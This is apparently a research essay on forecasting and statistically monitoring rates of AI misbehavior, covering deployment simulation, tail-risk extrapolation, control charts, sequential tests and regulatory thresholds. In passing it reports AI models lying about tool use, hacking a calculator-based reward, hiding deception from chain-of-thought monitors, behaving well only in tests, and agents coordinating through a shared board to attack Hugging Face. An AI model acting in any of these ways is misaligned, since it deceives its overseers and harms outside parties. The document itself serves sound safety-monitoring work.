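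| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before the results were known | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the results were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first set would have been available when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and it did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's announcement of the method describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

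### Why the forecasts miss

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because users send the new model different requests. After release, a developer can separate the two by running the simulation again with the new model's own conversations:

forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate with old conversations ÷ rate with new conversations) × (rate with new conversations ÷ observed rate)

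The first two rates in the product both come from simulations of the new model, and their ratio measures the effect of changed requests. The second ratio measures the difference between the simulation and the live service. The two errors can cancel. If changed requests double the forecast and an unrealistic setup halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, the setup caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic setup, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations to reduce the effect of changed requests.

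A developer can also check the setup before release by simulating the model it already has. In simulation, GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in production, so the simulation was clearly too low. If it is too low by the same factor for the new model, the developer can correct the forecast:

adjusted forecast = old model's production rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)

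For harassment this gives 56.0 × (36.5 ÷ 37.6) = 54.4. The observed rate was 63.4, so the adjustment reduces the error from a factor of 1.7 to 1.2. Across the nine categories of disallowed content with the necessary figures, the median error falls from about 1.5 to 1.25, slightly better than the 1.35 from assuming GPT-5.2's rate. The adjustment looks promising, but it made two forecasts noticeably worse, and nine categories from one release are weak evidence.

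Comparing the forecast with the rate measured in production would not reveal some errors. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a new model's chain of thought reveals fewer of its deceptions, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low, and the forecast will look accurate.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change constantly. A developer can't restore every system to its earlier state. The developer also can't run an unreleased agent on live systems, since the agent might do the damage the developer is trying to predict.

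Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is about what guessing would produce.

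When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past work in this way, its misbehavior rates were close to those in real use. This is a good test of the simulated tools but an easy test of the forecast, because neither the requests nor the model had changed. A new model may approach a task very differently, which would make the original run less useful for simulating realistic tool responses.

### Forecasts from public conversations

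Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private ones. The people chatting had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5-series models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, but usually couldn't tell whether a model's rate is above or below a particular threshold unless the two were far apart.

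WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can run the same conversations through models from different developers. But Williams and colleagues checked forecasts based on it only against ChatGPT's production rates, and WildChat's conversations also came from ChatGPT users, so the errors could be larger for other companies' models.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Deployment simulation can detect only behavior that appears in the sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, give this weakness with rare events as a reason to develop other methods. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the illustrative service would still have 5,000 incidents a day.

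In 2025, Anthropic tried to forecast such failures with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. The method relies on a language model's output being partly random. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Anthropic calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. A developer who measures it can learn something about risk even from a test that produces no harmful answers.

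Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger service will receive riskier queries. To predict how risky, the developer first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher probability. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score follows a nearly straight line once the score is high enough:

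ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The developer fits the slope a, which is negative, and the constant b to the ten riskiest queries in its test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, it sets the share to 1/n:

−ln n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

It then converts the score back into a probability, pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)). These steps imply that −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

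Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Then −ln p is multiplied by 0.75, falling from 9.21 to 6.91. Applying the same factor repeatedly gives the other rows of the table.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
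| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Extrapolation |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Extrapolation |
| 1 billion | 29% | Extrapolation |

The last row, a day on the illustrative service, is a million times the size of the test. Anthropic checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because generating billions of queries to check against would cost too much.

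### How far off the extrapolations were

Anthropic tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers used four Claude models from 2024, or earlier versions of those models, to test the method. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword instead of sampling full answers and judging them.

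| Forecast quantity | Average error | Average error of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | about 50× | about 250× |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6× to 7× | 2,000× to 11,000× |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | about 20× | about 300× |

Anthropic's method fitted a line to the highest scores, while the simpler method fitted a bell curve to all of them. Anthropic's method was much better, but its errors were still large. A few very bad forecasts raised its average error, though 72% of its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. It forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so it gave false reassurance less often.

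In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error in forecasting the highest elicitation probability was only a factor of about 1.5. Testing complete answers is closer to what a developer would want to measure, but the true probabilities were generally larger and therefore easier to estimate.

Small errors in the fitted line matter more when the developer wants a frequency. In the invented example, about one query in 100 billion would elicit the behavior at least half the time. If the factor were 0.70 instead of 0.75, such queries would be about 35 times as common. Two test sets from the same service could easily differ that much, because each line depends on only ten queries.

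A rate threshold needs the average elicitation probability over all queries, which is the expected number of incidents per query. The developer can recover it from A, the forecast chance of at least one incident in n queries:

rate ≈ −ln(1 − A) / n

If A is 9.5% for 100,000 queries, the rate is 0.1 per 100,000, or 1,000 incidents a day on the illustrative service. If that estimate were off by up to a factor of 20 in either direction, the true number would be between 50 and 20,000 a day.

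These forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. The misuse tests contained only attempts to obtain harmful information, so their results describe the risk per attempt, not a rate for the whole service. Real attackers may also learn from failed attempts and change their approach, a possibility Anthropic did not study.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by asking the same question repeatedly takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces this computation with importance sampling. The method adds a pattern to the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then samples from the altered model.

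A monitor checks each answer. To correct for the alteration, every harmful answer receives the weight

probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability of the answer from the altered model

The sum of these weights, divided by the number of answers, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. Suppose 1 in 10 of the altered model's answers is harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. In 500 answers, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

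The researchers tested this on five open models and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

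Wording affects the probability of misbehavior so much that a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to the rate across a service. For one harmful request to Microsoft's Phi-4, an ordinary rewording raised the estimated probability from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers forecast the risk of unseen queries, but they used 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the other 70%, an extrapolation of little more than twofold. Going from a test to a live service requires a far larger extrapolation.

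The method requires access to the model's weights, which most people outside the developer don't have. It also requires a reliable monitor and an altered model that misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original can give a harmful answer that the altered model almost never gives, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The tests did not include agents, multi-turn conversations or models that reason before answering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also offers practical tools for generating rare outputs and estimating their probability.

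### Estimates that need no examples or no access

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. The method would describe statistically how a model's internal activity varies across a chosen range of inputs, then follow that description layer by layer to the output. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be extreme at once. If each is extreme on 1 input in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40).

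If 20 features were each extreme 1 time in 100, independently of one another, the probability of all 20 being extreme at once would be 1 in 10^40, and no one could find such an event by sampling. But that figure depends almost entirely on independence. If the features were always extreme together, the probability would be 1 in 100. The Alignment Research Center's proposal also assumes a detector with a reasonable chance of recognizing any catastrophe, and the center acknowledges that its experiments had not yet beaten importance sampling.

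A rough estimate could still help identify a model that deliberately behaves well in tests. Such a model would occasionally mistake real use for a test, or a test for real use, so it should be far more likely than a harmless model to cause a catastrophe. A developer could notice a difference that large without knowing either probability precisely.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of extreme responses without access to the model's internals. They generate prompts by a fixed random procedure and keep those that produce the most extreme responses. They then sample variations of these prompts that produce responses at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep the top tenth in each of three rounds and 20 of the next 100 responses reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 20 per 100,000. They used this method to estimate the probability of excessively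 long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 responses. However, the random prompts aren't a sample of what users write, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

### Which forecasts can anchor a threshold

GPT-5.4 offers a rough test of whether deployment simulation can be used to set triggers for investigation. OpenAI could have promised, for example, to investigate any of the 20 categories whose observed rate exceeded the expected rate by a chosen multiple.

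| Trigger | Categories above it, using the simulation forecast | Categories above it, using GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the expected rate | 5 | 5 |
| 3 times | 3 | 3 |
| 5 times | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of twice the forecast rate and one of twice GPT-5.2's rate would each have led OpenAI to investigate five categories. Both would have flagged calculator hacking, emotional reliance and extremism. The forecast threshold would also have flagged fabricated facts and claims of real-world experiences. GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts was only 1.2 times GPT-5.2's, and its rate of claiming real-world experiences was lower than GPT-5.2's, so these two alarms would mostly have revealed bad forecasts. The threshold based on GPT-5.2's rate would also have flagged hate and lying about tools, whose rates more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

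The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, so a trigger based only on the forecast would not have fired. An accurate forecast doesn't make the behavior acceptable, so the developer has to decide before release whether to tolerate the increase. After release, it should keep the old model's rate as a second reference.

With that safeguard, deployment simulation is good enough to set a provisional threshold for fairly common misbehavior. The developer should allow for the forecast being off by a factor of at least two or three, and replace it with a measured rate after a few weeks. Forecasts are less reliable for misbehavior that occurs only a few times per 100,000 turns, because they may depend on a handful of flagged replies.

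The methods for rarer behavior are not accurate enough to support a trigger set at two or three times the expected rate. They are more useful for deciding which risks to study first, though the choices are still sometimes wrong. When Anthropic used its forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, it picked the better one 63% of the time, or 79% when the resulting risks differed by a factor of more than 100.

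A rough forecast may still be enough to stop a release. If a single incident would be intolerable, a developer doesn't need to know whether to expect 50 a day or 20,000.

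## When is a rise in the rate more than noise?

After release, the operator can compare the number of incidents in each sample with the number it expected. These will seldom match, even when the underlying rate hasn't changed, because some samples will contain more incidents than others by chance. A trigger has to allow for that variation and still detect a real rise.

### Comparing a count with its expected value

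Suppose the background rate of a misbehavior is 10 per 100,000 turns, and the operator of the illustrative service labels 700,000 randomly chosen turns each week. The operator should expect an average of 70 incidents a week. If incidents are rare and independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the expected count. The square root of 70 is about 8.4, so about two weeks in three will have between 62 and 78 incidents.

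A week with 105 incidents would be 4.2 standard deviations above the average. If the true rate were still 10 per 100,000, a count at least that high would occur in about one week in 17,000. Statisticians usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A count of 85 would meet that standard, and in larger samples, so would much smaller rises in the rate.

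| Turns labeled | Expected incidents | Smallest count significant at 5% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 7 | 13 | 86% |
| 700,000 | 70 | 85 | 21% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1,053 | 5.3% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | about 100,520 | 0.5% |

In 10 million turns, chance would produce a 10% rise, from 1,000 incidents to 1,100, only about once in 1,000 samples. If the operator could label a whole day's traffic, even a rise from 10 to 10.05 incidents per 100,000 turns would be significant, though no user would notice it. But in 70,000 turns, a jump from 7 incidents to 12 would not be significant, although the rate might really have risen by 70%.

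A trigger therefore needs a minimum size of change as well as a significance level. The operator might promise to investigate when the measured rate is at least 1.5 times the background rate and chance would produce a count that high less than once in 1,000 samples. A count of 105 against an expected 70 meets both conditions. A count of 1,100 against an expected 1,000 is too small a rise, and 12 against 7 could too easily be chance. A stricter operator might wait until it was 95% confident that the true rate had risen by at least half, which would take 123 incidents in a weekly sample where 70 are expected.

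These calculations assume that the background rate is known exactly. OpenAI estimated its rates for GPT-5.2 from about 200,000 conversations, in which a rate of 10 per 100,000 is only 20 incidents. If the operator estimated its background rate from a sample that small, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between that rate and 105 incidents in 700,000 turns about one time in 20, instead of one in 17,000.

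### Incidents that come in clusters

The Poisson calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but they can come in bursts. A faulty update or a popular prompt can cause a burst, and so can a single user who pushes the model into the same failure dozens of times.

Suppose a monitor reads all the traffic for a rarer misbehavior and expects 70 incidents a week. Nine times in ten an incident occurs alone, and one time in ten a single user causes a burst of 11. If the bursts are independent of each other, the variance of the weekly count (its squared standard deviation) exceeds the expected count by a factor of

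average squared burst size ÷ average burst size = 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5

The standard deviation is then √(6.5 × 70), or 21, and a week with 105 incidents is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The operator can reduce this problem by counting affected users instead of incidents.

Bursts from single users matter much less in a small random sample. A sample of 700,000 turns from a week's 7 billion contains one turn in 10,000, so it will seldom include two incidents from the same burst. Popular prompts and faulty updates still change the sampled count because they affect millions of conversations.

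Agents that communicate can produce much larger clusters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, METR found that 9 had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent.

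The 1,200 agents influenced each other, so a repeat of the evaluation might have produced no attack at all. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 58%, repeats would produce about 700 attackers each time, with a standard deviation of 17. Because the agents did not act independently, the 700 incidents provide little more evidence than a single incident would about how often such attacks begin. Each incident still counts when judging the scale of the attack.

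### Correcting for overdispersion

Overdispersion is variation in counts beyond what independent random events would produce. An operator can measure it from past weeks in which it believes nothing went wrong. Suppose eight such weeks, each with 700,000 labeled turns, had 52, 93, 61, 80, 72, 46, 89 and 67 incidents. The average is 70, but the counts are far more spread out than a Poisson distribution would predict. The overdispersion factor φ compares the two:

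φ = sum of (count − 70)² ÷ (7 × 70) = 1,984 ÷ 490 ≈ 4

The 7 is the number of weeks minus one. The corrected standard deviation is √(4 × 70), or about 17, twice the Poisson figure. A week with 105 incidents is now 2.1 standard deviations above the average. Chance would produce a count at least that high about once in 50 weeks, which is too often to meet the one-in-1,000 condition.

Eight weeks of counts give only a rough estimate of φ. If the counts follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 17, so the operator should keep updating the estimate as more quiet weeks accumulate. The operator should also leave out weeks with known faults, since including them would widen the range that looks normal.

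The correction for a larger sample depends on why the counts vary. If the true rate itself moves up and down by a typical fraction v from week to week, then

variance = expected count + (v × expected count)²

In the example, 283 = 70 + (v × 70)², so v is about 21%. In a sample of 10 million turns, the standard deviation would be about 211 incidents instead of the Poisson figure of 32. The 10% rise that looked convincing is then only about half a standard deviation. Labeling more turns would not help, because the rate would still vary from week to week even if the operator labeled every turn.

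In ChatGPT, rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between releases. Williams and colleagues left GPT-5.4 out of that comparison because its two-week window was too short, and they excluded weeks with unusually few conversations. Even so, some of the variation is sampling noise. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly, each week would have about 27,000, and a rate of 10 per 100,000 would mean only about three flagged turns. System-prompt updates caused an unknown part of the remaining variation. For both reasons, an operator that blamed the model for every unusual week would often be wrong.

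### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to detect changes in a process. The simplest kind plots each week's count and raises an alarm when the count passes a fixed limit, often three standard deviations above the average. With an average of 70 and a corrected standard deviation of 17, that limit is 121 incidents a week.

Comparing weekly counts works poorly for very rare events, because the count is usually zero or one. The operator can instead record how many turns pass between incidents. Suppose a serious misbehavior normally occurs once in 10 million labeled turns. By chance, about one gap in 1,000 would be shorter than 10,000 turns, but an operator who waited for a gap that short would miss most real rises. Counting the turns it takes to collect four new incidents is more sensitive. That total normally averages 40 million, and it would fall below 4.3 million by chance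 only about once in 1,000 times.

A fixed weekly limit also misses small rises that persist. Five weeks at 90 incidents would never cross a limit of 121, although together they are strong evidence of a change. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several weeks:

new total = old total + this week's count − (expected count + k)

If the result is below zero, the operator sets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h.

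The reference value k determines the size of rise the chart is best at finding. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), k should be half the shift the operator wants to catch. Among charts with the same average time to a false alarm, this choice finds that shift soonest. A common target is a shift of one standard deviation. For the illustrative service, that is 17 incidents a week, or a rise from 10 to about 12.4 per 100,000 turns. So k is 8.5, and the operator subtracts 78.5 from each week's count and sets h at four standard deviations, or 68.

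In this invented run, the true rate rises at the start of week 4.

| Week | Incidents | Count − 78.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 83 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 61 | −17.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 92 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 85 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 6 | 101 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| 7 | 79 | 0.5 | 43 |
| 8 | 96 | 17.5 | 60.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 11.5 | 72 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the sixth week after the rise, although no single week came near 121. The total was last zero in week 3, so the operator also gets a good estimate of when the change began.

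Designers judge a chart by its average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. This number should be high when the rate hasn't changed and low after it shifts. The next table compares the CUSUM chart with a fixed weekly limit of 117 incidents, chosen to give false alarms about as rarely as the chart does. The figures assume that weekly counts are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17.

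| True rate, per 100,000 turns | Average weeks to an alarm, CUSUM | Average weeks to an alarm, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 335 | about 350 |
| 12.4 | 8.4 | 26 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The CUSUM chart detects the 24% rise in about two months, compared with six for the fixed limit. The fixed limit detects a doubling slightly faster. An operator can run both charts on the same counts if it accepts about twice as many false alarms.

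False alarms come at irregular times, so one can come well before the average of 335 weeks, or more than six years. The chance of one in the first year is about 14%. In an example from the software company SigmaXL, a chart averages 370.4 samples before a false alarm, but half of the false alarms come within 255 samples. If the true rate moved slowly up and down, false alarms would be even more frequent, because several high weeks in a row would no longer be independent.

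### Sequential tests from vaccine surveillance

Health agencies face a similar problem when a new vaccine reaches millions of people. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health plans, checks medical records every week for an excess of particular illnesses. Testing each week at the 5% level would eventually produce a false alarm for almost any vaccine.

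The project began with the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two fixed hypotheses: that the vaccine adds no risk, and that it multiplies the risk by a number chosen in advance. In Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, a member of the project recalls that tests for a 20% increase and for a doubling gave opposite verdicts on the same vaccine. The reason is easy to see with 70 expected incidents and 84 observed. For a chosen multiple RR, the evidence is

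expected × (1 − RR) + observed × ln(RR)

For a 20% increase this gives +1.3, which slightly favors a rise. For a doubling it gives −11.8, which strongly favors no change, because 84 is much closer to 70 than to 140. An AI operator that tested only for a doubling could therefore conclude that a rate 20% above normal had not risen.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) to solve this. It uses the multiple that best fits the data, which is the observed count divided by the expected count. When more incidents than expected have occurred, the statistic is

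LLR = expected − observed + observed × ln(observed ÷ expected)

Both counts run from the start of surveillance. The operator sets a maximum length of surveillance, measured in expected incidents, and raises an alarm if the statistic ever reaches a critical value. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated critical values that keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 5%.

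Suppose the operator launches a model, labels a million turns a week and expects a serious misbehavior 0.2 times per 100,000 turns, or twice a week. It plans to watch for ten weeks, so it expects 20 incidents in total, and it won't raise an alarm on fewer than three. The critical value is then 3.29.

| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2.30 |
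| 3 | 6 | 14 | 3.86 (alarm) |

If the true rate has doubled, this test has a 93.6% chance of detecting it within the ten weeks, and when it does, it takes a little over three weeks on average. If the rate has risen by half, the chance is 49.2%. Extending surveillance to 50 weeks raises the chance to 98.2%, but detection then takes 14 weeks on average. The published figures are for continuous checking, so weekly checks would be slightly slower.

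Without the minimum of three incidents, a single incident in the first 4,900 turns would raise an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva found that ruling out such early alarms allows a lower critical value later. Raising the minimum from one incident to six increased the chance of detecting a doubling from 92.1% to 94.8% and slightly shortened the average delay.

MaxSPRT is better suited to the weeks after a launch than to indefinite monitoring. If the operator counts the expected 18 incidents in nine weeks and the rate then doubles, the totals after week ten will be 22 observed against 20 expected, which barely raises the test statistic. A CUSUM chart is better at catching such a late rise because it resets to zero after quiet weeks.

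The 5% guarantee also depends on three conditions that an AI service may break:

- Incidents must be independent. If they arrive in clusters, false alarms will be more common than 5%.
- The expected count must be right. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) provides a version for uncertain expected counts.
- Past data must stay the same. As *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, sequential methods assume that the data in earlier tests will not change, so relabeling old traffic with a new monitor partway through would invalidate the calculation.

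Vaccine monitoring also shows why an alarm should be investigated before anyone draws a conclusion. Of the 18 vaccine studies reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), 15 set their alarm threshold in advance, but only six followed up with a more rigorous analysis. The review also describes an early signal that the shingles vaccine Shingrix had raised the risk of a rare nerve disorder fivefold, an increase that did not last as surveillance continued.

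### Testing many categories at once

An operator that tests 20 categories every week at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a week. If the categories are independent, 64% of weeks will have at least one. Testing chat and agents separately in each of ten languages would raise the number of tests to 400 and the expected number of false alarms to 20 a week.

The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Dividing by 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% per week, and dividing by 1,040 (20 categories for 52 weeks) keeps it at 5% per year. The table shows how much harder these stricter cutoffs make it to detect a real rise in a category with 70 expected incidents a week, assuming Poisson variation.

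| Significance level per test | Incidents needed | False alarms a year, 20 categories | Chance of catching a 50% rise in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | about 47 | 98% |
| 0.25% | 96 | about 2 | 82% |
| 0.005% | 106 | 0.04 | 47% |

The first row has 47 false alarms instead of 52 because incidents come in whole numbers, and the chance of 85 or more incidents is slightly below 5%. Under the strictest rule, even a week with 105 incidents would not raise an alarm.

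Retesting can work better. The operator tests every category at the 5% level, then labels another 700,000 turns for each category that fails and acts only if the second sample fails too. False alarms again fall to about two a year, but the chance of catching a 50% rise is 96% instead of 82%. In a typical week, only about one category needs the extra labeling.

A second sample from the same week protects only against sampling noise. If a briefly popular prompt had raised the true rate that week, both samples would show the increase. The operator would have to wait for another week's data or look for the cause.

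### Finding the cause of a rise

The date of the change is a good starting point, because the operator can compare it with its log of software updates, model releases and news coverage. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) name three indispensable tools for investigating an alarm in vaccine surveillance: a temporal scan to find the period in which cases cluster, analyses that adjust for differences between groups, and a review of medical charts. Reading a sample of the flagged conversations is the equivalent of the chart review.

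Suppose the measured rate rises from 10 per 100,000 turns last month to 24 this month. The operator can check five possible causes in order, though several can act together.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor changed | Run the new monitor on last month's conversations | Last month's rate becomes 12 instead of 10 |
| The mix of use changed | Reweight last month's rates to this month's mix | Last month's rate becomes 15 |
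| Publicity led users to provoke or report the behavior | Recalculate this month's rate without imitations of the publicized case | This month's rate falls from 24 to 21 |
| The system prompt changed | Replay the same conversations with the old and new prompts, using one model | No difference |
| The model changed | Replay the same conversations with the old and new models, using one prompt | The new model's rate is 1.4 times as high |

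The first three comparisons leave a rise from 15 to 21 unexplained. That is a factor of 1.4, which matches the replay of the two models, though real results would seldom agree so closely. The new model is therefore 40% worse, rather than 140% worse as the raw figures suggested.

Checking the monitor should come first because every later comparison depends on it, and rescoring old conversations takes few resources. The Vaccine Safety Datalink had a similar problem in its early work. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. Davis attributes the result mostly to health plans getting better at recording seizures. When the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

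The mix of use can change because different people are using the model. Gandhi and colleagues warn that early vaccine recipients tend to be at higher risk than later ones. People who try a new model on its first day may likewise give it harder tasks than later users do, so the operator should compare similar users and tasks before attributing a rise in the rate to the model.

Publicity can increase user reports even when the AI misbehaves no more often than before. If reports rise but the rate in a random sample of conversations stays flat, users are probably reporting a larger share of incidents. In 2005, a cluster of reports linked a new meningitis vaccine, Menactra, to the same nerve disorder. The Vaccine Safety Datalink searched the records of all its members instead of waiting for reports, and found no increase in the disorder.

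The sampled rate will rise if users copy a publicized prompt to provoke the behavior. Those incidents are real, and they may matter most when the content is dangerous, so the operator should report the rate with and without them. The rate without them shows whether ordinary users now face more misbehavior.

Replaying fixed conversations separates changes in the system prompt or model from changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues published enough figures to make this comparison for the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The table compares the change in rate in real traffic with the change when both models answered conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in service.

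| Category | Change in ChatGPT traffic | Change in replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.2× | 1.8× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.64× | 0.61× |
| Harassment | 1.13× | 0.97× |
| Sexual content | 1.24× | 0.92× |

The change of model seems to account for most of the rise in hate and all of the fall in help with violent crime. The small rises in harassment and sexual content do not appear in the replays, so they more likely come from different requests, other product changes or noise. These conclusions are tentative, partly because the counts are small. If each replay covered about 200,000 conversations, the hate figures come from roughly 29 and 50 flagged replies, and the factor of 1.8 could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.8. The replays also differed from the live product, although using the same setup for both models should cancel part of that error.

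The operator should choose conversations by topic or risk score, without looking at how either model answered, and replay them with both models. Replaying only the conversations in which the new model misbehaved might save money, but a model's replies are partly random, so even the new model would misbehave less often the second time. If the old model does better than the original replies in those conversations, that is weak evidence that it is safer.

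A concurrent comparison avoids many of these difficulties. The operator keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the old model after the launch and labels the same number of turns from each group. Both groups then have the same monitor, the same week's news and, on average, the same kinds of request, so weekly movements that affect both equally largely cancel out. If the old model has 70 incidents in 700,000 turns and the new one has 105, the difference is 2.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise at least this large in about one in 250 comparisons. Vaccine researchers use concurrent comparisons less often than historical ones. In the review by Gandhi and colleagues, 44% of studies had a concurrent group and 78% used historical rates.

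Even a clear difference between two models doesn't explain why the new one is worse. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review deep investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need broad access, including permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

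## Which existing rules act on a rate?

An operator that has traced a rise in misbehavior to its model must also determine whether the rise obliges it to act. Other industries have long had laws and technical standards for similar questions, and a few of these rules base the obligation on a rate. AI laws and developers' safety frameworks nearly always base it on something else, usually a dangerous capability or a single very harmful event.

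### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 comes closest to the kind of threshold an AI developer would need. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents" that are not serious, and of expected side effects. Under Article 87, they must report each serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died or suffered an unexpected and serious decline in health, and within 2 if the incident poses a serious threat to public health.

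Under Article 88, the manufacturer chooses its statistical method and observation period in advance and records both in its post-market surveillance plan, which sets out how it will track the device once people are using it. It also states how often it expects such incidents and measures any increase against that figure. National authorities can then make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

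A statistically significant increase triggers the duty only if it could affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and if the incidents create risks that the benefits don't justify. An AI operator would need a similar condition, because even a trivial rise is statistically significant in a large enough sample.

Article 88 doesn't specify a denominator. Article 86, which covers regular safety reports on riskier devices, requires the number sold, an estimate of the population using them and, where practicable, how often people use them. A company that makes blood glucose meters may know how many it has sold but have to guess how many tests people run. An AI developer can usually count turns in its own products exactly.

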